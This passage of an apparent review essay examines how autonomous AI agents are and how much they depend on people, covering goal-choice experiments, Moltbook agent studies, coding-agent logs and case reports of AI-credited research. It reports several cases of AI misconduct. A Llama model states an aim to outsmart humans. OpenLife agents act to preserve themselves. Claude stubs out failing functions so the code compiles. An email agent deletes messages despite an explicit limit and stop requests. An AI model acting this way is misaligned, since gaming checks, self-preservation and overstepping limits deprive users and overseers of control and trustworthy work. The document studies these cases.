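$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} q_i \ln q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$. The table gives $e^H$ for each group's average entropy because it is easier to interpret than $H$. $e^H$ is 6 for a player who chooses all the potions equally often and 1 for a player who always chooses the same one.

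| Player | Chose the same potion again | Variety ($e^H$) | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. GPT-5's median test score was 17%, the score expected of a player who knew one recipe out of six. Claude also stayed with one potion but usually failed to find its recipe. Centaur switched potions often and learned little. People tried different potions, gradually worked out recipes, and then often cycled through the potions they had learned, as if rehearsing them.

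Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. This seems a little unfair. The instructions described a game about making potions, and players weren't asked to learn all the recipes, so making the same potion 144 times was a legitimate, though very dull, way to play.

Test scores also varied less between runs of the same model than between people, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 percentage points for each model's runs and 32 for people. However, accuracy during free choice varied more between runs of GPT-5 or Qwen than between people.

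The main result held under several changes to the experiment. GPT-5, which had used minimal reasoning, became even more repetitive when prompted to think step by step, choosing the same potion again 98% of the time. Telling models to act as a student in a psychology study made little difference.

To check whether the text version of the game had caused the models' narrow choices, the researchers had GPT-5.4, which can operate a computer, play a reconstruction of the online game that people had used. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated the same potion and ingredients even when they were wrong. Some of its failures may reflect trouble with the screen, but the text format alone is unlikely to explain the narrow choices.

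Gemini, an important exception, chose potions with nearly as much variety as people did and learned almost every recipe, so a language model can explore a set of goals. The study tested one small game, and newer models may do better.

### Having a goal, keeping it and choosing a good one

These experiments leave little doubt that models can generate goals. An agent that invents a new search algorithm without being asked has set itself a goal in the ordinary sense. But a model's statement of a goal is weak evidence that it is pursuing that goal. One Llama model trained with *Absolute Zero* wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues reasonably found this concerning, but they don't report that the model acted on it.

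The evidence is mixed on whether models' tendencies are stable. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with runs of the same ten models in an almost empty folder, and the models that produced more in one setting generally produced more in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79). Yet individual models' rates changed with the wording of the prompt and between repeated runs. A model can also have a stable tendency without keeping to a particular goal. For instance, all three Opus 4.1 agents philosophised, but one moved from the Ship of Theseus to chaos theory within a few cycles.

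A model can also keep a goal without working hard at it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use their full abilities on an assigned goal. Many models measured blocks carefully when measuring was the whole task, but when asked to build the tallest possible two-block tower, they took too few measurements to find the tallest blocks.

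In these experiments, people supplied the standard for judging whether a goal was worth pursuing. *Absolute Zero* counts an exercise as good if it helps the solver learn, and Molinaro and colleagues tested how many recipes a player knew. Matching human choices isn't always desirable. In a second game, about filling fishing nets, people tended to stick with one kind of catch after a better one became available, and Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs.

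An institution may prefer an agent that sets itself few goals. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used their test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. The university picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or contained filler.

### Whether preferences from training are the model's own

Szeider thinks the agents' behaviour most plausibly comes from their training on human writing, and Qwen3-4B's calculators and password generators also suggest this. This origin alone doesn't make the preferences someone else's, since most philosophical accounts of autonomy don't require a preference to originate with the agent.

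Experiments can show whether a preference belongs to the model or to the situation. In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first on the list. The researchers varied which potion came first, so the preference was for the list position rather than the potion. GPT-5's preference for easy goals is more robust. It chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 93% of the time. It chose the easier goals 86% of the time when acrobatic moves replaced the potions, and 92% of the time when the goals had invented names. The preference is GPT-5's own in the modest sense that it helps predict what GPT-5 will do in a new setting.

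None of these experiments applied Gerald Dworkin's stricter test of whether a model can examine a preference and reject it for good reasons. Researchers could interrupt the potion game to point out that repeating a known recipe teaches nothing, then see whether GPT-5 changes its choices. They would also have to try bad reasons, since a model that simply does what it is told would respond to both. A lasting change would be more convincing than a brief one. Nachkov and colleagues' agent adjusted its tasks after feedback from a user, but it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared.

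The *OpenLife* agents come closest to revising their own aims, because they rewrite the files that specify their identity and how they should act. But the researchers had first made the agents' survival depend on a budget and removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. An agent that saves money to survive is therefore acting on a concern that the researchers deliberately allowed and could remove by editing the same files.

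## Observation of deployed agents and the people behind them

Someone who watches agents on the open internet sees only what the agents do and has to infer what people contributed, whereas researchers running an experiment know what they told an agent and when.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a discussion site that resembles Reddit but admits only AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and files on the agent owner's computer. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete, and the story spread around the world.

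Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from posts that people had prompted. OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals, a mechanism called the heartbeat, and Moltbook at first told agents to check the site every four hours or more. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any moment, and Li assumed that such requests would make the timing irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), which divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap:

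$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are 0.7 and 4.6 hours, so the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) are 0.18 and 1.16. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

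In the site's first fourteen days, 9,838 agents posted at least five times, which was enough to classify them. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six originators had timing data. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

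### Problems with the timing method

Irregular timing has many causes besides a human prompt. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, or miss a check because someone closed the laptop or ran out of tokens. It may also wake on schedule and decide not to post. If an agent posts at a random fraction $q$ of its scheduled checks, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-q}$, so it must post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

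A shutdown of the site may have distorted the scores further. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after security researchers found its database open to anyone, and it returned on 3 February. Li puts the gap at 44 hours, although the times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The paper's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing this gap. If it was left in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during the shutdown, would have a CoV of about 1.6 and would count as human-influenced under Li's rule. Even a 44-hour gap would put the CoV just over 1. This affects only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown, but in Li's shorter windows after the restart, the autonomous share was much higher, between 39% and 48%.

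The site's own instructions also changed during the fortnight. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found archived copies showing that Moltbook shortened the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed both versions in turn would look less regular as a result.

Li looked for other signals that might confirm the classification. Timing had almost no association with promotional language in the posts (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) or with the kind of Twitter account the owner had. Li takes this to mean that the signals reflect different kinds of human influence, but the same result could also occur if timing revealed little about human influence.

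That leaves the restart as the main validation. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first. However, the site had cancelled every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect even an agent that ran entirely on schedule. A quick return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but it is little evidence of who wrote the posts. Li also contradicts this conclusion elsewhere in the paper, saying that scheduled agents resumed before human-operated ones.

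The agents were not necessarily acting alone. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and 404 Media reported that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. In the early data, four accounts wrote almost a third of all comments, typically within seconds of one another. A script almost certainly posted them, and a person presumably started it for a purpose, so neither "autonomous" nor "human-influenced" describes the comments well. Li's percentages are best read as a rough measure of how regularly agents posted.

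### What later studies of Moltbook found

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days. Of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, 99 had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. These figures include comments as well as posts, so they aren't a direct test of Li's classification, but they show how irregular an automated account's timing can be.

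The same study identifies a human input that posting times can't reveal. Every agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out, so whoever edits the checklist changes the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. When the site told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist, after which upvotes on comments rose by about a tenth. Other things changed on the site at the same time, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

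Owners also write private files that describe their agent's personality and rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that these files make an agent more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, though some owners give their agents much more latitude than others. An agent's public description predicts little about what it posts. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each post with the stated persona of the agent that wrote it, using a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly matched pairs would pass. Only 5.8% of the real posts passed it.

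*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts. Agents resembled their own owners more than chance would predict on 37 of 43 features, such as topics and sentence length. The resemblance was slight, with a typical correlation of 0.07. Of the 37 resemblances, 32 remained when the researchers dropped every agent with a CoV above 1, so the result doesn't depend on the agents that Li would call human-influenced.

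Luo and colleagues think agents absorb their owners' habits from chats and files during everyday use. They note that agents without a public description also resemble their owners, but those agents may still have private instruction files. If this explanation is right, owners shape their agents without meaning to. In the study, 34.6% of the agents also revealed sensitive personal information about their owners.

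De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October 2026 and counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented, about 12% of those registered. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than 90%. An agent on a heartbeat could in principle have continued indefinitely, but someone had to keep its computer running and pay for its model.

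### How long coding agents work without interruption

Companies that sell agents can observe much more than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

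By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step, which is plausible, though they may also attempt harder tasks. The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches.

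Users sometimes interrupt an agent to correct it, but many wait until it stops and then object. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied sessions that developers shared from open-source projects. Users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, but after about 46% of prompts they objected to what the agent had done. Users seem to normally make short requests and then correct the results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in other coding tools, in which developers rarely specified the task up front and refined it as they went.

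Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it, using about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Users rated by a classifier as experts in the task got about twelve actions from a prompt, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. So people kept most of the decisions about goals while giving the agent considerable operational autonomy, and the agent did more on its own when they knew what to ask for.

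*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. A person who supervises several agents can't follow any of them closely, so human input per agent probably falls even if the person works just as hard.

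### What a company's own logs can and cannot show

Logs reliably record when an agent stopped, which actions the user approved and whether the user interrupted. The length of a turn is harder to interpret, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so would appear less autonomous.

Logs don't show whether a user who approves everything is watching the screen, or what happens afterwards. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees separate requests and often can't tell which belong to the same job or whether someone later reviews the result. It estimated that 73% of the actions in this traffic had a person involved in some way. Claude produced that estimate and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper limit. However, a reviewer outside the software would leave no trace in the data.

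Anthropic's later study excludes non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably work with the least supervision in such use, so averages across interactive sessions probably understate how independently agents work overall. Both companies also sell the products they are measuring, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying conversations.

Independent data are also biased. *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that *SWE-chat* includes only developers who installed a logging tool and chose to publish the records, which limits it to a few hundred projects and favours sessions that went well. Users in those sessions still objected to nearly half of what the agent did, and the bias towards successful sessions makes that finding more persuasive.

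### The workforce behind the models

Usage logs start when a user opens the program, so they omit the earlier work of the many people who helped train the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a safety filter.

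As models improved, developers needed people who could still find fault with the models' answers, so they now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks, reference answers and rubrics. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that the recruitment company Mercor had more than 30,000 such experts and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of over $85 an hour. Those figures imply roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per expert, so most of them must work only occasionally.

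The industry that supplies training data is large. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI had $870 million. The workers received only part of this revenue.

Another group builds training environments, such as a copy of an online shop where an agent practises placing orders while a program checks the result. In September 2025, TechCrunch cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that the start-up Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 salaries to build them. The salaries suggest that companies consider this work hard to automate.

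In contrast to the Kenyan case, developers need fewer people to label answers when a program can check them, and they will pay a lot for someone who can write that program well.

### Human work in products sold as automatic

These workers all contribute before a model is used, but others work while it is in use, sometimes without the customer knowing. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville studied people who do small online tasks in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020) and found three kinds of work for AI: preparing data, checking outputs, and standing in for a system that can't yet do the job.

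US prosecutors alleged an extreme case of the last kind in April 2025, when they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Investors had put more than $40 million into the company, believing that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had placed the orders by hand.

In many cases, it is unclear how much a deployed system relies on people. Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers leave a store without visiting a till. In 2024, The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the system. Both descriptions could be partly true, because checking a shopper's bill also produces a training example.

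### The autonomy coefficient

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a measure to expose products that secretly depend on human labour:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{decisions made by AI alone}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

If software handles 380 of 1,000 customer requests and people handle the rest, $\alpha$ is 0.38. Mairittha and colleagues would not call a product with $\alpha$ below 0.5 an AI product, and they suggest a target of about 0.8 before release. In their one case study, an unnamed product scored 0.38, and its successor reached 0.85 after three rounds of redesign.

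The measure would be useful for a product like Nate's, since a company that had to publish an $\alpha$ near zero could hardly claim the product was automatic. But one case shows little about how well the measure works elsewhere, and its details allow some odd results. A decision still counts as the AI's own if a person reviews it later, so a firm that checked every answer the next morning could score 1. During the trial stage, the measure counts how often the AI and a person reach the same decision, so the score rises when both make the same mistake and falls when the AI is right and the person is wrong.

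The coefficient also gives every decision the same weight. In a coding session with 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, the proportions that Anthropic found would have the user making 7 of the planning decisions and 18 of the execution decisions. $\alpha$ would then be 0.75, even though the user decided most of what the session was for.

The largest omission from $\alpha$ is human input made before the system is used. Mairittha and colleagues say that when people relabel data or redesign the system, they directly increase future $\alpha$. So if the firm with a score of 0.38 hired experts to write thousands of model answers and retrained its software on them, its score might rise to 0.85. Customers would need fewer people during use, which is a real gain in operational autonomy, but the experts' work would appear in the score only as greater independence.

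A fuller measure would count human time in both periods. If people spend $P$ hours preparing a system that then handles $N$ tasks, and $d$ hours on each task during use, the human time per task is

$$h = \frac{P}{N} + d$$

If preparation takes 2,000 hours, that comes to 12 minutes per task over 10,000 tasks and about 7 seconds per task over a million. Preparation time per task falls as use grows, while $d$ stays the same unless the system or its supervision changes. This is why companies will pay so much for preparation, and why a widely used agent can depend heavily on people's earlier work even though each task takes very little of anyone's time. Hours are still a crude measure, since a checklist that one person writes in an afternoon can direct a hundred thousand agents.

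## Case reports: who did what in work credited to AI

Case reports describe what people contributed to a system's work, whereas counts of hours and approvals show only how much they put in. Each report covers one piece of work, usually in the words of someone who took part. It can therefore show that a person and a model once divided a job in a certain way, but not how often that division works.

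The table compares six cases from 2026 using the same five questions. Framing a problem means making it definite enough to work on, and steering means changing the direction of the work once it has begun.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who framed it | Who steered | Who checked | How often people stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge at first, later mostly Claude | Proof-checking software, which outsiders also ran | Often, over about six weeks |
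| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude solved a related problem | Claude | Claude | Copies of Claude, mathematicians, proof-checking software | Repeatedly, but mostly with encouragement |
| Minimum spanning trees (November) | It was already a famous open problem | Earlier researchers | Mainly GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors | Very little, by their account |
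| Elliptic-curve seeds (October) | Anthropic staff, after a public bounty | An Anthropic employee | Apparently Claude | An outside cryptographer | Unclear, but the search took under 30 minutes |
| Port of Bun to Rust (May) | Sumner | Sumner and Claude, using existing code and tests | Sumner, by changing the agents' instructions | Tests, a compiler, copies of Claude, Sumner | On most of 11 days |
| Deleted email (February) | Yue | Yue | The agent | Yue, by watching | Several times, at first without effect |

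### Guidance in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and by his own account he also found the starting point. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses zeros that count more than once. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, so if it has $N$ different zeros and each counts $m$ times,

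$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

A polynomial of degree 12 whose zeros each count three times can have at most four different zeros. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to use this method on the original problem.

Alpöge had new ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. There they looked at chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another and could stand in for the repeated zeros. Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge writes that this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of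 the advanced theory used in the later steps.

Alpöge supplied an important idea, and Claude supplied at least one more and most of the technical work. Alpöge's account doesn't establish whether Claude could have found his idea alone. The account is also partly Claude's, because Claude searched the records and drew up the timeline that Alpöge published. Alpöge warns that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary of the parts he knows least.

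The proof can be checked without relying on anyone's memory, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks, one of them using a second, independently written checking program, and none found an error. A proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein also explains why the five main theorems do. People are taking much longer to understand the argument. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

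### A result from someone who gave no mathematical guidance

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a related result with much less human guidance. Jarred Sumner, an engineer at the company who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where they would all be if the hypothesis were true, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

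Sumner's messages during the work contained no mathematics and were mostly variants of "keep going". One of them restarted the work after 650 failures, when it might otherwise have ended. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, but with only one run, it is impossible to tell whether the encouragement mattered or Claude just needed a second, longer attempt. A script could have sent "keep going", but it couldn't have supplied Alpöge's idea.

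People contributed most of the background. Claude's proof combined several published results, and copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the discovery. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then studied the proof, and two outside experts examined it.

### Credit for the spanning-tree algorithm

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. If the links between three towns have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the tree consists of the first two. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a method that makes random choices and takes time proportional to the number of links. They wanted an equally fast method without random choices, and *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) provided one.

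*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a result whose three authors say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They describe their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. Researchers build their reputations on having ideas, so they had little obvious reason to understate their part. But the problem already had a precise definition and a known target for speed when it came to them.

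There is no agreed way to word such credit. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which addresses a neighbouring problem and cites the spanning-tree result, states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with the writing. The models may have done less in that project, or its authors may have used "assisted" for work that Khanna and colleagues would have described more generously. Someone would have to read the records of both projects to find out.

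### Tracing the elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve depends on a "seed", a 160-digit binary number. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it of choosing them to create a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story, in which the NSA's Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

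The story was wrong. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. In under 30 minutes, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the computer's clock time.

Leaving the story out of the prompt may have helped, since it had misled human searchers for years. But the story was online, so Claude may well have known it from training. To test whether the omission helped, someone would have to repeat the search with the story in the prompt.

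Outsiders can check the answer without trusting Anthropic. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a new version of the algorithm, which produced ten published seeds from six starting times in 1997 and 1998. Coincidence can't explain this. Those two years contain about $2^{26}$ seconds, and trying around 8,000 ($2^{13}$) candidates for each second gives $2^{39}$ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated 160-digit seed would be among them is

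$$\frac{2^{39}}{2^{160}} = 2^{-121}$$

The same procedure also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for why the agency skipped them. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty, so people probably did a fair amount of work besides asking the question.

### What Bun's old code and tests supplied

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner created it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time rewrote the program in 11 days in May 2026.

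The agents had an unusually complete specification. The 535,496 lines of Zig showed what Bun should do in almost any situation, including many that nobody would think to write down. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. An agent could settle most questions about the intended behaviour by reading the old code or running a test, without asking Sumner.

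Rust requires code to specify which part of the program is responsible for freeing each piece of memory, which the Zig code didn't do. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the conversation into a written guide. Other agents then traced how the program used its memory and proposed rules for managing it. So some of the framing was new, and Sumner and the model each did part of it.

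Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, agents that shared a folder interfered with one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject suspicious workarounds. The tests would presumably have exposed the empty functions eventually, so his intervention may have saved time without changing the final result.

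The new version passed the whole test suite on six platforms, with no tests removed, but users and developers later found 19 new faults. One fault, which the suite's million checks did not cover, came from an instruction inside a debugging check. Zig ran the instruction in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the release version, which broke part of the development server.

There is outside evidence that the port works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which suggests that it already runs on the Rust version of Bun. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year, but Anthropic owns both Bun and the model that did the work.

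### An instruction that the agent apparently lost

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, first described the email failure herself, in posts on X in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

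Yue blamed compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of a session's record with a summary when the record becomes too long for the model to process. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction. That would also explain why the test inbox caused no trouble.

Her explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. But her question repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's prompt during the deletions.

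Unlike many agents that exceeded their authority in experiments, this one received an explicit limit. If Yue is right, the agent failed because its limit was stored as ordinary text that the scaffold could shorten. A rule in the email software that blocked deletion without approval would have survived compaction. Yue chose the task, stated the limit and watched the work, which shows that human input can fail to control an agent even when the person does most things sensibly.

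### Missing attempts and missing comparisons

Five of the six cases are successes, but they don't show how often such work succeeds, because companies and researchers choose which results to announce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Its success rate would be 93% if it had attempted 400 problems, but under 1% if it had attempted 40,000.

Some announced successes are also wrong. In November, a physicist published a paper that credited GPT-6 Astra and claimed a quantum theory of gravity, and OpenAI's leaders shared it. Oppenheim (2026) argues in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper avoids or assumes away the main difficulties and doesn't come close to such a theory. Physics has no equivalent of a proof checker for a claim like this, so readers depend on experts who have time to respond.

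Reporting results on a set of problems is more informative than reporting one result. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, took ten unsolved problems from each of several public collections and gave each problem to one agent with the same short prompt. The agents solved all ten problems of one type and averaged about 30 minutes per problem. Readers at least know how many attempts were made, although Rybin chose the problems, and readers have to trust that he did so before seeing the results.

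The people reporting these cases often have an interest in them. Anthropic employs Alpöge, Sumner and the team that traced the seeds, and it sells the model they credit. Outsiders have checked the proof, the seeds and the use of the new Bun, but those checks don't show who had which idea. The August result is easier to investigate because Anthropic published detailed transcripts of Claude's work. Yue's report is more credible than most because it made an alignment researcher look careless.

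Case reports also lack a comparison with the same work done without the person, though events occasionally provide a rough substitute. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson notes that the two proofs give different numerical bounds. The companies used different models and staff, which suggests that no single person's guidance was essential, though people at both companies may have guided the models in similar ways.

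### Whether people did all the conceptually hard parts

Roitblat expected models to fail on unsolved problems that need a new representation. One clear exception would refute that as a general claim, but it would not show how often exceptions occur.

The best candidate is one of the 372 results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even fairly good approximate solutions are hard to find. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable and its citations often irrelevant, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks will expose an error, and the new one differs from the codes her field normally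 uses. Inventing it looks very much like finding a new representation. Moshkovitz had no evident reason to overstate the model's achievement, but she was reacting on the first evening, before anyone had understood the proof properly.

The spanning-tree paper credits GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas, which supports the same conclusion if that credit is accurate. The Riemann proof is more mixed evidence because Alpöge supplied the analogy that made the later steps possible. The Bun port is weaker evidence because Sumner and his colleagues had already designed the program that the agents translated. Together, the cases make it hard to maintain that people do *all* the conceptually hard parts, but they don't show how often models do them.

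A badly framed problem can still spoil good work. Rybin asked Astra to minimise a measure of error for an image-recognition network, but the measure was a poor proxy for the network's usefulness. Astra reduced the measured error, and the network classified every training image correctly. However, it got only 70% of new images right, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

People also chose the starting problem in every case. The choice was a large contribution from Alpöge, who saw a promising approach, but a small one from Sumner, who only had to name a famous problem. In Sumner's case, Claude then found a different result that it could prove, recognised it as an advance and offered to write a paper about it. But earlier mathematicians had already established that the share of zeros was worth improving. No model in the six cases posed a new question that mathematicians then thought worth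 years of work, as Riemann did in 1859.

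## Arguments for removing the dependence and for keeping it

Whether developers should remove the dependence on people is a separate question from whether autonomy requires removing it. Coding agents already carry out long jobs using data, goals and tests that people supplied, so operational autonomy doesn't require the dependence to end. Goal autonomy would require some of it to end, but that doesn't make ending it desirable, and a person could accept every premise of Roitblat's argument and still welcome its conclusion.

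### Learning from experience instead of from people

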